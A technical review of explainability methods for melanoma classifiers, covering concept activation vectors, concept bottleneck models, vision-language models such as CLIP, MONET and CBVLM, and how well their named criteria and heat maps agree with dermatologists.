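A criterion is decodable if a separator can detect it from the activations, and it is used if the diagnosis depends on it. In the two-activation example, suppose the gradient of the melanoma score were (0.8, −0.6) for every image. The derivative along the streak vector would be 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. Streaks would be as easy to decode as before, but a step along the streak vector would not change the melanoma score. A criterion can easily be decodable but unused in practice, because developers often start from networks that already respond to lines, spots and colours after training on everyday photographs.

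The accuracy of a separator therefore measures only whether a criterion can be decoded from the activations, and so do the F1 scores for ExAID. Kim and colleagues added the derivative to measure whether the classifier uses the criterion, but it describes the effect of a tiny step in activation space, which may lead to activations that no real lesion produces. ExAID keeps only the derivative's sign, so a criterion that barely affects the score gets the same wording as one that decides the diagnosis. Lucieri and colleagues say that they lacked a meaningful way to scale the effect.

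Rahman and colleagues tested TCAV on 16 classifiers that they had trained to detect one checklist criterion each. They matched the training images on the other six criteria, so that each classifier would have little else to learn from. Their version of TCAV identified the right criterion for 11 of the 16. They also trained a network on shuffled melanoma labels, from which it could learn nothing about melanoma. Its largest TCAV effect was still 83% as large as the median for real melanoma classifiers. The shuffled network's output hardly varied from image to image, but TCAV counts only the signs of derivatives, so even tiny ones produced extreme scores.

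### Criteria that share a direction

Two criteria that often occur together can have similar vectors. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Explaining Explainability* with computer-generated images of coloured shapes. They trained a network to recognise striped triangles, using images in which only triangles were red. TCAV gave high scores to stripes and triangles, as it should, but also to red. The network correctly classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles, whatever the triangles' colour, so it probably did not rely on red. The score for red was high because the red vector pointed partly in the same direction as the triangle vector.

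Rahman and colleagues found the same problem with skin lesions. They trained a classifier to separate images with high and low scores for blue-whitish veil, but the two groups differed more in blood vessels (by 1.22 standard deviations) than in veil (by 0.33). TCAV still identified veil as the criterion the classifier had learned, because its example images were selected using the same veil scores and its concept vector therefore captured the same mixture of signs as the classifier.

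As a partial remedy, Kim and colleagues proposed choosing negative examples that show a related concept. A vector fitted to distinguish irregular streaks from regular ones has to encode the irregularity, whereas one fitted to distinguish irregular streaks from no streaks may mostly encode the presence of streaks. This would help with adjectives such as "atypical", but it doesn't separate irregular streaks from the other signs of melanoma unless the researcher also matches the images on those signs, which is difficult with small datasets such as PH2.

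Nicolson and colleagues do not think researchers should abandon the method. They recommend comparing the vectors for related criteria to see whether they point in the expected directions. They also labelled rulers and dark corners in derm7pt so they could fit vectors for these possible confounders. A developer could use a ruler vector to test whether moving towards "ruler" raises the melanoma score.

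### Different layers and different examples

The choice of layer can change the result. In the experiments with coloured shapes, the concept "cross" had a positive influence on one class at one layer and a negative influence at the next, although separators detected it with over 93% accuracy at both. Nicolson and colleagues also compared concept scores with the random baseline across layers. In a network trained on everyday photographs, for 14% of the combinations of concept and class, the score at a quarter or more of the layers fell on the opposite side of the baseline from the score at the rest. They recommend testing several layers and list the 2020 study by Lucieri and colleagues, which reported results for one layer, among the papers that would have benefited.

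Retraining the network also changes the scores. When Rahman and colleagues retrained the same architecture with a different random seed, the rank correlation between the two sets of TCAV results averaged only 0.32. Most of this instability probably comes from TCAV rather than from real differences between the networks, because two other methods gave correlations of 0.88 and 0.98 for networks paired in the same way. Rahman and colleagues limit their criticism to the versions and layers they tested, which included final layers where the score can only be 0 or 1.

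The example images matter too, especially the negatives, which lack the concept. In *Concept activation vectors*, Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) showed mathematically that a vector can depend strongly on the rather arbitrary choice of negatives. Nicolson and colleagues saw this with derm7pt. Their separators for clinical criteria were only 50–65% accurate with random images as negatives, but 60–75% accurate with images that experts had labelled as lacking the criterion.

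One response is to replace the trained separator with the difference between the two sets' average activations, as in the two-activation example. *ConEx* (2026) does this and cites earlier work that found it more robust to small changes than a trained separator. Averaging over many fits, as in ExAID, also reduces the variation due to sampling. With either approach, a researcher still has to decide whether "without irregular streaks" means random lesions, lesions with no streaks or lesions with regular ones, and each choice can produce a different vector for the same criterion.

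## Training a classifier to predict the criteria

Developers with enough labelled images can train a network to predict streaks and the other criteria, then derive the diagnosis from those predictions, instead of searching a finished network for a streak direction. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) named this design and compared it with ordinary networks on knee x-rays and photographs of birds. The bird models with this design mispredicted about 3% of attributes such as wing colour and beak shape, while linear classifiers fitted to an ordinary network's activations mispredicted about 9%. An ordinary network can evidently classify images well without representing experts' concepts very clearly.

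### From image to criteria to diagnosis

A concept bottleneck model consists of two functions. The function g turns an image x into one score per criterion, and f turns those scores into a diagnosis:

diagnosis = f(g(x))

Because f never receives the image, two lesions with identical criterion scores always get the same diagnosis. A dermatologist can also change a score and see how the diagnosis changes, which Koh and colleagues call an intervention. For example, if she decides that the reported streaks are hairs, she can set the streaks score to zero and f recalculates the diagnosis. When Koh and colleagues simulated an expert who corrected some of the models' mistakes about concepts, accuracy rose well above that of an ordinary network. They add that an intervention means little if the model predicts the concepts poorly, since the score labelled "streaks" may then measure something else.

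The simplest f is a fixed rule, such as a checklist total. It needs no training, and a dermatologist can check it by hand. The usual alternative is a learned linear layer, which multiplies each criterion score by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability. Unlike a simple count, the layer can learn to give little weight to a criterion that g detects poorly, but it can also learn weights that no dermatologist would accept.

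There are three ways to train f. In independent training, f learns from the experts' labels. In sequential training, it learns from g's predictions and can adapt to their errors. Joint training fits both functions at once by minimising the diagnosis error plus λ times the criterion error, so when λ is small, the criterion scores can drift towards whatever helps the diagnosis. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) demonstrated this drift with models that had one concept each. The joint model predicted the target far better than a predictor that received the concept's true value, so its concept score must have carried other information. Independent and sequential models did only about as well as that predictor.

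### The 2024 classifier

In 2024, Chanda and colleagues trained a ResNet50, pretrained on everyday photographs, to predict the criteria on their list. The system then applies a fixed rule that classifies a lesion as melanoma if at least two melanoma criteria are detected. The training loss does not include the diagnosis.

They chose a minimum of two criteria because it gave the best trade-off between sensitivity and specificity. They compare this rule to the seven-point checklist, which also needs at least two criteria to reach three points, but the rules are not equivalent. The checklist classified the brown lesion from the earlier sections as a nevus because its irregular streaks and off-centre dark area are both minor criteria, which score one point each. Both signs have counterparts among the ten melanoma criteria of the 2024 list, so a system that detects both classifies the lesion as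 a melanoma under the two-criteria rule.

The rule counts only melanoma criteria. The system predicts "nevus" whenever it finds fewer than two of them, so the eight nevus criteria have no effect on the outcome. When the display lists "symmetrical combination of patterns" or "melanoma simulator" as the reason for a nevus, the network detected that criterion but the rule did not use it.

The main text does not fully specify how to rebuild the system. It gives no cut-off for counting a criterion as "detected". It sets a threshold of 0.7, but only for telling doctors that there is strong evidence of a criterion. It also describes an output layer with one neuron, which cannot produce a separate score for each criterion. This description may refer to the comparison network.

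The training loss has two parts:

L = 1 × L_C + 10 × L_A

L_C is the cross-entropy, which grows as the predicted criteria depart from the dermatologists' labels. L_A, the attention loss, measures how badly the network's Grad-CAM maps match the regions that the dermatologists outlined. For one image it is

L_A = 1 − (1/C) × Σ [2AH / (A + H)]

and training averages it over the images. The sum runs over the C criteria, A is the Grad-CAM map for a criterion, and H is the dermatologists' region for it. The fraction is the Dice coefficient, which is twice the overlap divided by the combined size of the two areas.

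Suppose a dermatologist's outline of the streaks covers four cells of the 7 by 7 grid, the Grad-CAM map covers six, and three cells are in both. The Dice coefficient is 2 × 3 / (4 + 6) = 0.6, so the mismatch is 0.4. With the weight of 10, the mismatch adds 4 to the loss. If the network gives the streaks a score of 0.85, the cross-entropy adds only −ln 0.85, or 0.16, assuming that both losses average over the criteria in the same way. Training therefore still pushes the network strongly to change when it detects streaks correctly but responds to the wrong part of the image.

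For an absent criterion, Chanda and colleagues set H to zero everywhere, presumably to discourage the network from highlighting anything. But the fraction in the published loss is then zero for any map, so this term is constant and doesn't train the network to change its map. With a small smoothing constant in the fraction, the loss would be lower for an empty map. Their formula for evaluating overlap has such a constant, so the loss in their code may have one too.

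Chanda and colleagues took the idea of training on attention maps from earlier work. They credit the architecture to Li and colleagues, and to Jalaboi and colleagues, who extended it to skin disease in *DermX* (2022). The DermX team had eight dermatologists label 554 images with a diagnosis, the signs that supported it and the location of those signs. The team trained one network, DermX, on these labels and a second, DermX+, with an added loss that guides its attention maps. The images were ordinary photographs of non-cancerous conditions. For their 2024 classifier, Chanda and colleagues applied the method to dermoscopy and melanoma, with more than six times as many images.

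### Locating criteria without outlines from experts

Outlining every criterion takes a dermatologist far longer than ticking criteria on a list. In *Coherent Concept-based Explanations in Medical Image*, Patrício, Neves and Teixeira (2023) tried to do without the outlines. Their network has one filter for each of eight criteria, and each filter produces a map of where it responds. The map's average is the criterion's score, and a single linear layer computes the diagnosis from the eight scores.

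Several loss terms shape the filters. One trains each filter to respond only when its criterion is present. Another pulls each filter's map towards a numerical representation of its criterion's name and away from those of the other names. Like the attention loss, a coherence loss uses the Dice coefficient, here to compare each map with an outline of the lesion. A separate network trained to find lesions in photographs produces the outlines, so no expert has to draw them. The researchers also black out everything outside the outline before classification, which would remove a ruler beside a lesion but not one lying across it.

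The coherence loss keeps the maps off the surrounding skin, but its target for every criterion is the whole lesion. A map for streaks at the lower left margin therefore scores better if it covers the entire lesion than if it covers only the streaks. Patrício and colleagues report that maps from three network architectures overlapped well, as one would expect if all three had learned to fill the same outline. The 2024 attention loss can teach a network where a particular criterion lies, but it requires extra annotation.

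The linear layer gives each criterion a percentage contribution to the diagnosis. For one melanoma, blue-whitish veil contributed 38%, irregular dots and globules 32%, and atypical network 30%. The network also wrongly predicted regular streaks and regular dots, but these contributed nothing. The explanation for another melanoma is harder to defend because it cites an atypical network, a blue-whitish veil and regression structures, none of which the network had predicted. The experts had labelled all three as present, so the explanation happens to be correct. This conflict can arise because a score too low to count as a detection still adds to the total when the layer multiplies it by a large weight.

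### Separate outputs for diagnosis and criteria

The 2024 classifier could learn only from images with criterion labels. In 2025, Chanda and colleagues concluded that this had limited its performance on new images and redesigned it. The new network has one output for the diagnosis and another for the criteria, both computed from the same internal features. Training minimises the diagnosis loss for every image, plus the criterion and attention losses for images with criterion labels.

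The redesign let them add 1,654 biopsied lesions from a multi-clinic collection to the 1,981 lesions already in use, without annotating the new ones. It also removed the bottleneck, so the system no longer computes its diagnosis from the criteria it lists. Koh and colleagues call this arrangement a multi-task model and point out that changing its concept predictions cannot change its diagnosis. The criteria still influence the diagnosis indirectly, because learning to recognise them shapes the features that both predictions use.

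To see how the designs differ, suppose a network gives the brown lesion these scores: 0.85 for streaks on part of the margin, 0.60 for an off-centre dark area, 0.35 for thick network lines, and 0.10 for a symmetrical combination of patterns (a nevus criterion).

With a detection cut-off of 0.5, the fixed rule counts two melanoma criteria and declares a melanoma. A linear layer might have learned weights of 1.5 for streaks, 1.0 for the dark area, 2.0 for thick lines and −2.0 for symmetry, with a constant of −2.0. The total is

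1.5 × 0.85 + 1.0 × 0.60 + 2.0 × 0.35 − 2.0 × 0.10 − 2.0 = 0.375

which converts to a melanoma probability of 0.59. In the two-output design, the diagnosis output produces its own score, say 0.91, and the criterion scores appear beside it. The table shows what happens when a dermatologist edits one criterion score and leaves the rest alone.

| Design | Original scores | Dark area lowered to 0.45 | Streaks set to 0 |
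|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Melanoma (2 criteria) | Nevus (1 criterion) | Nevus (1 criterion) |
| Linear layer | Melanoma (0.59) | Melanoma (0.56) | Nevus (0.29) |
| Two outputs | Melanoma (0.91) | Melanoma (0.91) | Melanoma (0.91) |

The fixed rule is easy to follow, but a small change near the cut-off can reverse the diagnosis. The linear layer responds more smoothly, but thick lines contribute 0.70 to its total, more than the dark area's 0.60, even though the network predicts that they are probably absent. A truthful explanation would have to mention them, which a dermatologist would find odd. If the network has separate outputs for the criteria and the diagnosis, she can reject every listed criterion without changing the diagnosis.

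### Bottleneck models from 2025 and 2026

*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) shows how 73 concepts contribute to a model's prediction for one melanoma. A blue-white veil adds 0.76 to the melanoma score, and the absence of uniform light-to-medium brown pigmentation adds 1.03. The largest contribution, 5.0, comes from a single concept that combines irregular dark blotches, asymmetric borders and variegated pigmentation. A bottleneck built on such a concept can in principle be inspected, but the concept is close to a description of melanoma itself. A dermatologist who sees the blotches but considers the border symmetrical would not know whether to accept it.

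*DermoGPT* (2026), a multimodal language model for dermatology, falls between a strict bottleneck and two separate outputs. It treats describing the lesion, reasoning about it and diagnosing it as separate tasks, and uses consistency between the answers to train and evaluate the model. This "soft" concept bottleneck, as the paper calls it, penalises a diagnosis that conflicts with the description, whereas the published losses of the 2025 melanoma classifier have no term for such conflicts. Consistency is still a weaker constraint than a strict bottleneck, because a model can learn to write a description that fits a diagnosis it reached in some other way.

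The models have changed more than the datasets used to test them. *CoPA* (2025), which predicts diseases from clinical concepts, uses PH2 and derm7pt, as Patrício and colleagues did. *Open-Linguistic Concept Unified Learning for Cross-Site Interpretable Dermatology Image Diagnosis* (2026) also uses PH2, to test what happens when someone corrects the concepts. CoPA sets aside 15% of each dataset for testing, which for PH2 means 30 images and about six melanomas. Detecting one more melanoma raises the sensitivity by about 17 percentage points, so small differences between models on PH2 mean very little.

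### Does predicting the criteria cost accuracy?

In both studies, Chanda and colleagues compared the balanced accuracy of the explainable classifier with that of a plain ResNet50. After their 2024 results, they wrote that they "refute the widely accepted notion of performance-interpretability trade-off". Many researchers expect an interpretable model to be less accurate, because it cannot use patterns that its human concepts leave out.

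| Test images | Explainable classifier (95% interval) | Plain ResNet50 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 81% (75.6–86.3%) | 80% (74.4–85.4%) |
| 2025, internal | 86.5% (83.2–90.0%) | 83.6% (79.3–87.7%) |
| 2025, external clinic | 76.9% (71.6–82.1%) | 77.1% (71.8–82.3%) |

The 2024 test set had 100 melanomas and 100 nevi, so a difference of one percentage point is about two lesions. Because both classifiers judged the same images, how much the overlap of their intervals matters depends on how often they disagreed. If exactly one of them was right on 30 of the 200 lesions, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −4 to +6 points. "Refute" is then too strong, because the result would be compatible with a modest drop in performance as well as a modest gain.

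Other comparisons in the 2024 study support its main result. When the researchers replaced ResNet50 with other standard networks, the explainable version did better in six of eight cases, counting ResNet50. An attention-based classifier reached 79%, and an ensemble of 18 networks that had won an international competition reached 81.5%. Making a classifier explainable therefore seems unlikely to reduce its accuracy much, at least on images from the same collection.

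But the labels may have made the task easier for the explainable classifier. The annotators already knew each diagnosis, so a network that learns to predict their labels is learning something close to the diagnosis. Its similar performance to a network trained on the diagnosis is therefore unsurprising. Labels from annotators who did not know the diagnosis would make a harder test.

Koh and colleagues found that the accuracy lost by using a bottleneck depends on the task. On knee x-rays, their bottleneck models graded arthritis at least as accurately as an ordinary network. Radiologists determine that grade from the same signs the models used as concepts, so the concepts contain nearly all the information required to predict it. On birds, the ordinary network misidentified 17.5% of the photographs, compared with 24.0% for independent training, 24.3% for sequential training and 19.9% for joint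 training. Joint training recovered most of the lost accuracy, but it is also the method that lets concept scores drift from their named meanings.

In melanoma, unlike in the knee task, a pathologist makes the final diagnosis by examining tissue under a microscope. Dermoscopic criteria are imperfect evidence for that diagnosis, so even flawless criterion scores would leave some lesions misclassified. *DermKG* (2026) makes a related argument about skin disease in general, based on an analysis that found a firm limit on how well concepts alone can identify individual diseases and a much looser limit for broad categories.

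Patrício and colleagues report a gain in accuracy rather than a drop. With one architecture, their model reached 85.7% plain accuracy on derm7pt, compared with 79.0% for a black-box network. However, their network reached 85.6% when they trained it on the diagnosis alone, without the criterion and coherence losses. The advantage over the black box must therefore come mostly from other differences in architecture or training, and the criteria seem to have neither improved nor reduced accuracy. Plain accuracy also makes the model look better than it is. It recognised 97% of the nevi in derm7pt but only 57% of the melanomas, for a balanced accuracy of 77%.

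Unlike the 2024 study, the 2025 study tests whether learning criteria as an extra task harms a classifier, since the diagnosis output no longer has to go through the criteria. Koh and colleagues had found a small benefit from this kind of training, which reduced the error on birds from 17.5% to 16.2%. In the 2025 study, the explainable classifier was 2.9 points ahead on internal images, but Chanda and colleagues report no significance test for that difference. The internal test set was a tenth of the data and contained at most about 80 melanomas, so catching five more of them would account for the whole lead.

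The explainable classifier's lead over the plain network disappeared on images from a clinic that contributed no training data. Its balanced accuracy was 9.6 points lower there than on internal images, while the plain network's was 6.5 points lower. The intervals are too wide to show that the explainable classifier loses more accuracy at a new clinic, but there is also no sign that learning dermatologists' criteria made it more robust. Its increase from 81% in 2024 to 86.5% in 2025 does not measure the effect of the redesign, because the test images and the training data both changed. The plain network also improved, from 80% to 83.6%.

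The 2024 comparison also trained both networks on the same images, although the plain network could have learned from many more. In 2025, Chanda and colleagues did not test a strict bottleneck on the external clinic's images, so its accuracy on patients from elsewhere is unknown.

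## Naming criteria with vision-language models

Concept activation vectors and bottleneck models need images already labelled for streaks, veils and the other criteria. Vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text, might avoid most of that labelling. If enough captions mention irregular streaks, the model may learn what they look like, and a developer can then look for them by name.

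### Similarity between a lesion and a phrase

Much of this work builds on CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training uses batches of images with captions from the internet. It raises the similarity between each image and its own caption and lowers the similarity between that image and the other captions. Similarity here means the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings:

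similarity = (x · t) / (|x| |t|)

where x is the image embedding and t is the text embedding. The result is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

A developer scores a criterion by embedding the photograph and a phrase such as "irregular streaks" and calculating their cosine similarity. If embeddings had only two numbers, the brown lesion from the earlier sections might be at (3, 4) and the phrase at (4, 3), which gives 24 / 25 = 0.96. Like a concept activation vector, the phrase's embedding provides a direction that represents the criterion, but it comes from words and needs no labelled examples.

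A weighted sum of the criterion scores then gives the diagnosis, as in a bottleneck model with a linear layer. The lesion is classified as melanoma if the sum, V, reaches a threshold.

A similarity score for "irregular streaks" is meaningful only relative to the scores of other lesions, so a score of 0.5 does not mean that streaks are probably present. The threshold on V accounts for this in the diagnosis, but showing a dermatologist whether streaks are present also needs a cut-off for streaks, and choosing a good one would still require some labelled images.

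### Criteria and class names as prompts

Patrício, Teixeira and Neves (2023), in *Towards Concept-Based Interpretability of Skin Lesion Diagnosis Using Vision-Language Models*, tested several versions of CLIP this way. They left the encoders unchanged and trained one linear layer on top of each to move images closer to the name of their own disease and away from the names of others. This training needed diagnoses but no criterion labels. They took the weights for the sum from an existing linear model for melanoma. They also removed the skin around each lesion from the images.

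The researchers compared three kinds of text. The simplest was the name of each disease, and the name most similar to the image became the diagnosis. The second was the list of criteria, combined as above. For the third, ChatGPT wrote five descriptions of each criterion, and the researchers averaged their similarities to the image. The table gives balanced accuracy for detecting melanoma, averaged over the CLIP versions.

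| Text compared with the image | derm7pt, original CLIP | derm7pt, added layers | ISIC 2018, original CLIP | ISIC 2018, added layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease names | 61.3% | 75.0% | 54.1% | 63.2% |
| Criteria | 65.4% | 75.4% | 60.6% | 70.4% |
| ChatGPT's descriptions of criteria | 64.1% | 74.9% | 61.2% | 69.9% |

Without extra training, CLIP performed little better than chance. The added layers improved it greatly. After training on only 40 to 60 images labeled with diagnoses, three CLIP versions performed nearly as well on ISIC 2018 as a model built for dermatology.

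Patrício and colleagues conclude that criteria are more reliable prompts than disease names. After training, criteria did better by 7.2 points on ISIC 2018, which was statistically significant, but on derm7pt the difference was only 0.4 points. The criteria may not account for all of the larger gap. The researchers tuned the threshold for V on validation images, whereas the disease-name method had no threshold to tune and had to choose among seven names. Because only about 11% of the ISIC 2018 test images are melanomas, a well-placed threshold alone can raise balanced accuracy considerably.

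The paper's main results also evaluate only the diagnoses, although derm7pt has labels that could be used to check whether a high streaks score corresponds to visible streaks. It may not always, because the added layers learned to bring melanomas closer to the word "melanoma", and the criterion phrases pass through the same text layer. If "irregular streaks" is embedded close to "melanoma", training will tend to raise the streaks score of every melanoma, including those without streaks. The sum would still be a strict bottleneck, but the scores in it would partly reflect the diagnosis rather than the criteria.

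### MONET and dermatological captions

Internet captions seldom mention pseudopods or peppering, so another option is to train on medical text. Kim, Gadgil and colleagues did this with MONET, a CLIP-type model, in *Transparent medical image AI via an image–text foundation model grounded in medical literature* (2024). Their linear model supplied the criterion weights for the 2023 study. According to *Synthesized clinical notes enable training robust multimodal AI models from unimodal dermatology datasets*, MONET was trained on 105,550 image–text pairs from PubMed articles and textbooks. In the Allen School's *MONET helps paint a clearer picture of medical AI systems* (2024), the lead author says that much medical AI research trains large models for high diagnostic performance, and that his team took a very different approach. MONET attaches medical terms to images, and developers can use these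 terms to examine their datasets as well as to build classifiers.

Kim and colleagues report that MONET labels concepts in clinical photographs about as well as models trained on concept labels. Clinical photographs are taken without a dermatoscope, so an atypical pigment network is hard to see in them. The result is therefore stronger evidence that MONET can label concepts such as "ulcer" than that it can label "atypical pigment network".

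*Data Alignment for Zero-Shot Concept Generation in Dermatology AI* (2024) argues that the vocabulary of medical captions does not match that of the everyday captions on which CLIP was first trained, and proposes using large language models to produce more natural wording. DermLIP keeps the two-encoder design but uses a text encoder already trained on biomedical literature. Neither change addresses a problem that is probably more basic for explanations. A textbook caption that mentions irregular streaks will often name the diagnosis in the same sentence, so training on such captions does little to teach a model to distinguish the two.

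### CBVLM

CLIP and MONET can only compare an image with a phrase. Larger vision-language models accept images and text together and answer in text, so a developer can ask them about each criterion. *CBVLM* (Patrício, Rio-Torto and colleagues, 2025) turns these questions into a two-stage procedure.

In the first stage, the model receives an image of the lesion, a short description of one criterion and a multiple-choice question, such as whether the pigment network is absent, typical or atypical. For Derm7pt, it answers five such questions, on network, streaks, dots and globules, blue-whitish veil, and regression structures. In the second stage, the model receives a new prompt containing the five answers and chooses the diagnosis that fits them. For the brown lesion, that prompt might list an atypical network and irregular streaks, with the other three criteria absent, and offer a choice between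 melanoma and nevus.

At both stages, the prompt can include up to four lesions from the training set with their correct answers. A separate image encoder finds the lesions most similar to the new one. This does not change the model's weights, and adding a criterion requires only a new question, whereas a trained bottleneck would need retraining.

Patrício and colleagues tried 12 openly available models with zero, one, two and four examples. For each dataset, the table compares the balanced accuracy of the best combination of model and number of examples with that of trained alternatives. CLAT is a concept-based network designed for retinal disease, which the researchers adapted to skin.

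| Dataset | Method | Diagnosis | Criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| derm7pt | Trained bottleneck | 74.0% | 75.7% |
| derm7pt | CLAT | 79.7% | 66.7% |
| derm7pt | Vision transformer trained on diagnoses | 82.3% | – |
| derm7pt | CBVLM | 85.4% | 70.2% |
| SkinCon | Trained bottleneck | 50.0% | 72.8% |
| SkinCon | CLAT | 68.2% | 62.6% |
| SkinCon | Vision transformer trained on diagnoses | 80.3% | – |
| SkinCon | CBVLM | 85.6% | 79.8% |

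Only derm7pt tests dermoscopic criteria. The paper lists SkinCon as dermoscopic, but its images are clinical photographs from Fitzpatrick 17k, and its 22 concepts are terms such as papule, plaque and ulcer. The trained bottleneck's balanced accuracy for diagnosis on SkinCon was also no better than chance, so CBVLM's large lead over it means little.

On derm7pt, CBVLM diagnosed much better than the trained bottleneck but was 5.5 points less accurate at naming the criteria. Patrício and colleagues suggest that questions with three options are harder for the models than yes-or-no questions. The scoring may also have contributed to the gap. The bottleneck was trained on 11 yes-or-no concepts, with "typical network" and "atypical network" as separate items, while CBVLM answered five questions, three of them with three options. If each method's score is an average over its own list, random guessing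 would score 50% on the bottleneck's list and only 40% on CBVLM's, so the gap would exaggerate the bottleneck's advantage.

CBVLM's diagnoses were 11 points better even though its criteria were apparently no better, probably because the second stage receives the image as well as the criterion answers. The model can therefore diagnose directly from the image, which a bottleneck prevents, although the paper describes the diagnosis as "grounded" in the criteria. In the tests without examples, the models performed worse when they diagnosed without any criteria. The criteria therefore seem to have some influence, but the prompt that listed them also described what each one looks like, and those descriptions may have helped by themselves.

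The solved examples may matter even more. Going from no examples to four improved the naming of criteria by over 15% for several models, including CheXagent, which was the best model on derm7pt when given four examples. CheXagent was built for chest x-rays, but the encoder that selected its examples, MedImageInsight, had been trained on dermatological images. If three of the four most similar lesions are melanomas, a model can do well by answering "melanoma" without examining the new lesion closely. The comparison did not include a simple vote among the retrieved lesions, so it is unclear how much the language model added to the search.

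The diagnostic result is also less certain than it looks. Twelve models and four numbers of examples gave 48 combinations, and Patrício and colleagues do not describe a separate set of images for choosing the best one. CBVLM's lead over the strongest earlier result on derm7pt, 83.2% from their own 2023 study, is about two points. Detecting four more of the 101 melanomas in the test set would account for that lead.

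The evidence that the method needs few labels is more convincing. The accuracy of the criteria on derm7pt hardly changed when the program could search only a tenth of the labelled images, or about 35 lesions. However, the models don't give probabilities with their answers, so a dermatologist cannot tell a borderline "atypical" from a clear one. Some models also failed to answer. SkinGPT-4 in particular often described the image when asked to choose between options.

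### Criteria in free text

SkinGPT-4 is designed to write such descriptions. *Pre-trained multimodal large language model enhances dermatological diagnosis using SkinGPT-4* explains how the developers connected an image encoder to the language model Llama 2 and trained the combination on 52,929 images of skin disease, with clinical concepts and doctors' notes. The system learned first to describe visible features and then to diagnose. A user uploads a photograph and receives a description of the skin's characteristics and a diagnosis.

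That account may have little to do with how the system reached the diagnosis. A language model writes one word or word fragment at a time, and each depends on the image, the prompt and the text so far. If the output starts with "melanoma" and then lists irregular streaks, the mention of streaks cannot have affected the diagnosis, because the model had already written it. If the list comes first, it can affect the diagnosis, but the model still has access to the image, so it could write about streaks and then base the diagnosis on a ruler in the image. With the weighted sum of CLIP similarities, a reader can calculate exactly how much the streaks score contributed, but a paragraph of reasons has no weights from which to calculate this.

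Researchers can at least check whether the named criteria are present. *Automated Skin Cancer Report Generation via a Knowledge-Distilled Vision-Language Model* compares reports written by a small model, trained to imitate a larger one, with labels from the seven-point checklist. Suppose a brown lesion is labelled with irregular streaks, irregular pigmentation and atypical network, and the report mentions the first two along with a blue-whitish veil and regression structures. The report includes two of the three labelled features, so its recall is 67%. Two of its four statements are correct, so its precision is 50%. The other two are hallucinations, a false detection rate of 50%. The model did well on the checklist's three major criteria (atypical network, blue-whitish veil and vascular structures) and less consistently on streaks, regression structures and pigmentation.

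A survey, *Self-eXplainable AI for Medical Image Analysis* (2024), warns that concepts generated by language models may be hallucinated or only weakly tied to the image. Such errors can be hard to notice in melanoma. A model that has classified a lesion as melanoma can report a blue-whitish veil because the two terms often occur together in its training text. The report will sometimes be right, since veils are more common in melanomas, and a score based on labels will then count it as correct even though the model never detected the veil.

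Tests of general chatbots often ask only for a diagnosis, and a correct one doesn't show whether the chatbot can name any dermoscopic criteria. *Artificial Intelligence in Dermatopathology*, a review, describes a test that used 807 images of melanomas and nevi and the prompt "Can you guess the most likely diagnosis?" ChatGPT-4o caught 96.5% of the melanomas in dermoscopic images but had lower specificity, and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the opposite pattern. In another test the review covers, ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 reached best accuracies of roughly 50% to 75% at detecting and subtyping basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. Developers have since released stronger models.

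Testing a report's faithfulness requires changing the criteria and observing whether the diagnosis changes, which checking the report against labels does not do. CBVLM would make this test easy, because a researcher could replace "irregular streaks" with "absent streaks" in the second prompt and keep the same image. The closest published CBVLM experiment compares diagnoses with and without criteria, but it removes the whole list at once, so it cannot show whether the diagnosis responds to what the list contains.

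## Testing where the classifier looked and whether dermatologists agree

Researchers can check a classifier's explanation without changing the image by comparing the criteria in it with those dermatologists name, and the heat map with the areas dermatologists outline. Chanda and colleagues made both comparisons in 2024, using answers from the first phase of their reader study. In that phase, clinicians diagnosed test images without machine support, chose criteria from the fixed list and outlined where they saw them.

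### Overlap in named criteria

The Dice coefficient, introduced earlier for comparing areas, also works for lists of criteria:

Dice = 2 × shared items / (items in the first selection + items in the second)

Suppose a clinician lists three criteria in the brown lesion from the earlier sections (streaks, an off-centre dark area and thick network lines), while the classifier outputs two (streaks and grey patterns). Only streaks appear in both lists, so the score is 2 × 1 / (3 + 2) = 0.4.

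| Who is compared | Mean Dice | Number of comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier and clinician, all readings | 0.27 | 1,089 |
| Classifier and clinician, both said melanoma | 0.46 | 366 |
| Classifier and clinician, both said nevus | 0.23 | 505 |
| Two clinicians | 0.28 | 5,165 |

Chanda and colleagues conclude that their system shows "strong alignment" with clinicians. The classifier did match a clinician about as well as a second clinician did, but median agreement was close to zero for both kinds of pair, so roughly half of the comparisons showed almost no agreement.

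A classifier could agree with clinicians more than they agree with one another if it learned the reasons they most often share. Suppose half of all clinicians name only streaks in a lesion, and the rest each name one criterion that nobody else names. Two clinicians picked at random would have an average Dice of 0.25, but a classifier that names only streaks would average 0.5 against them.

The score of 0.46 for melanoma looks better, but guessing can produce a fair part of it. Three of the ten melanoma criteria apply only to special cases, such as scars or the palms and soles. If a clinician picked three of the other seven at random and the classifier picked two, their mean Dice would be 0.34. If each picked only one, it would be 0.14. How far 0.46 exceeds chance depends on how many criteria the clinicians and the classifier usually named.

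For nevi, the low score is probably due in part to "melanoma simulator", the classifier's most common explanation and one that many clinicians rejected. In the remaining 218 readings, the clinician and the classifier disagreed about the diagnosis. The published averages imply a mean overlap below 0.1 for these readings, which is expected because the list separates melanoma criteria from nevus criteria. The overall figure of 0.27 therefore partly measures agreement on the diagnosis. The same must be true of the 0.28 for pairs of clinicians, which Chanda and colleagues do not break down by diagnosis. Without that breakdown, we cannot tell whether 0.46 is higher or lower than the overlap between two clinicians who both suspect melanoma.

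### Overlap in marked regions

The explainable classifier's Grad-CAM maps had a mean Dice coefficient of 0.48 with the clinicians' outlines, compared with 0.39 for the plain ResNet50. The difference was statistically significant, and six of the eight network architectures tested gave similar results.

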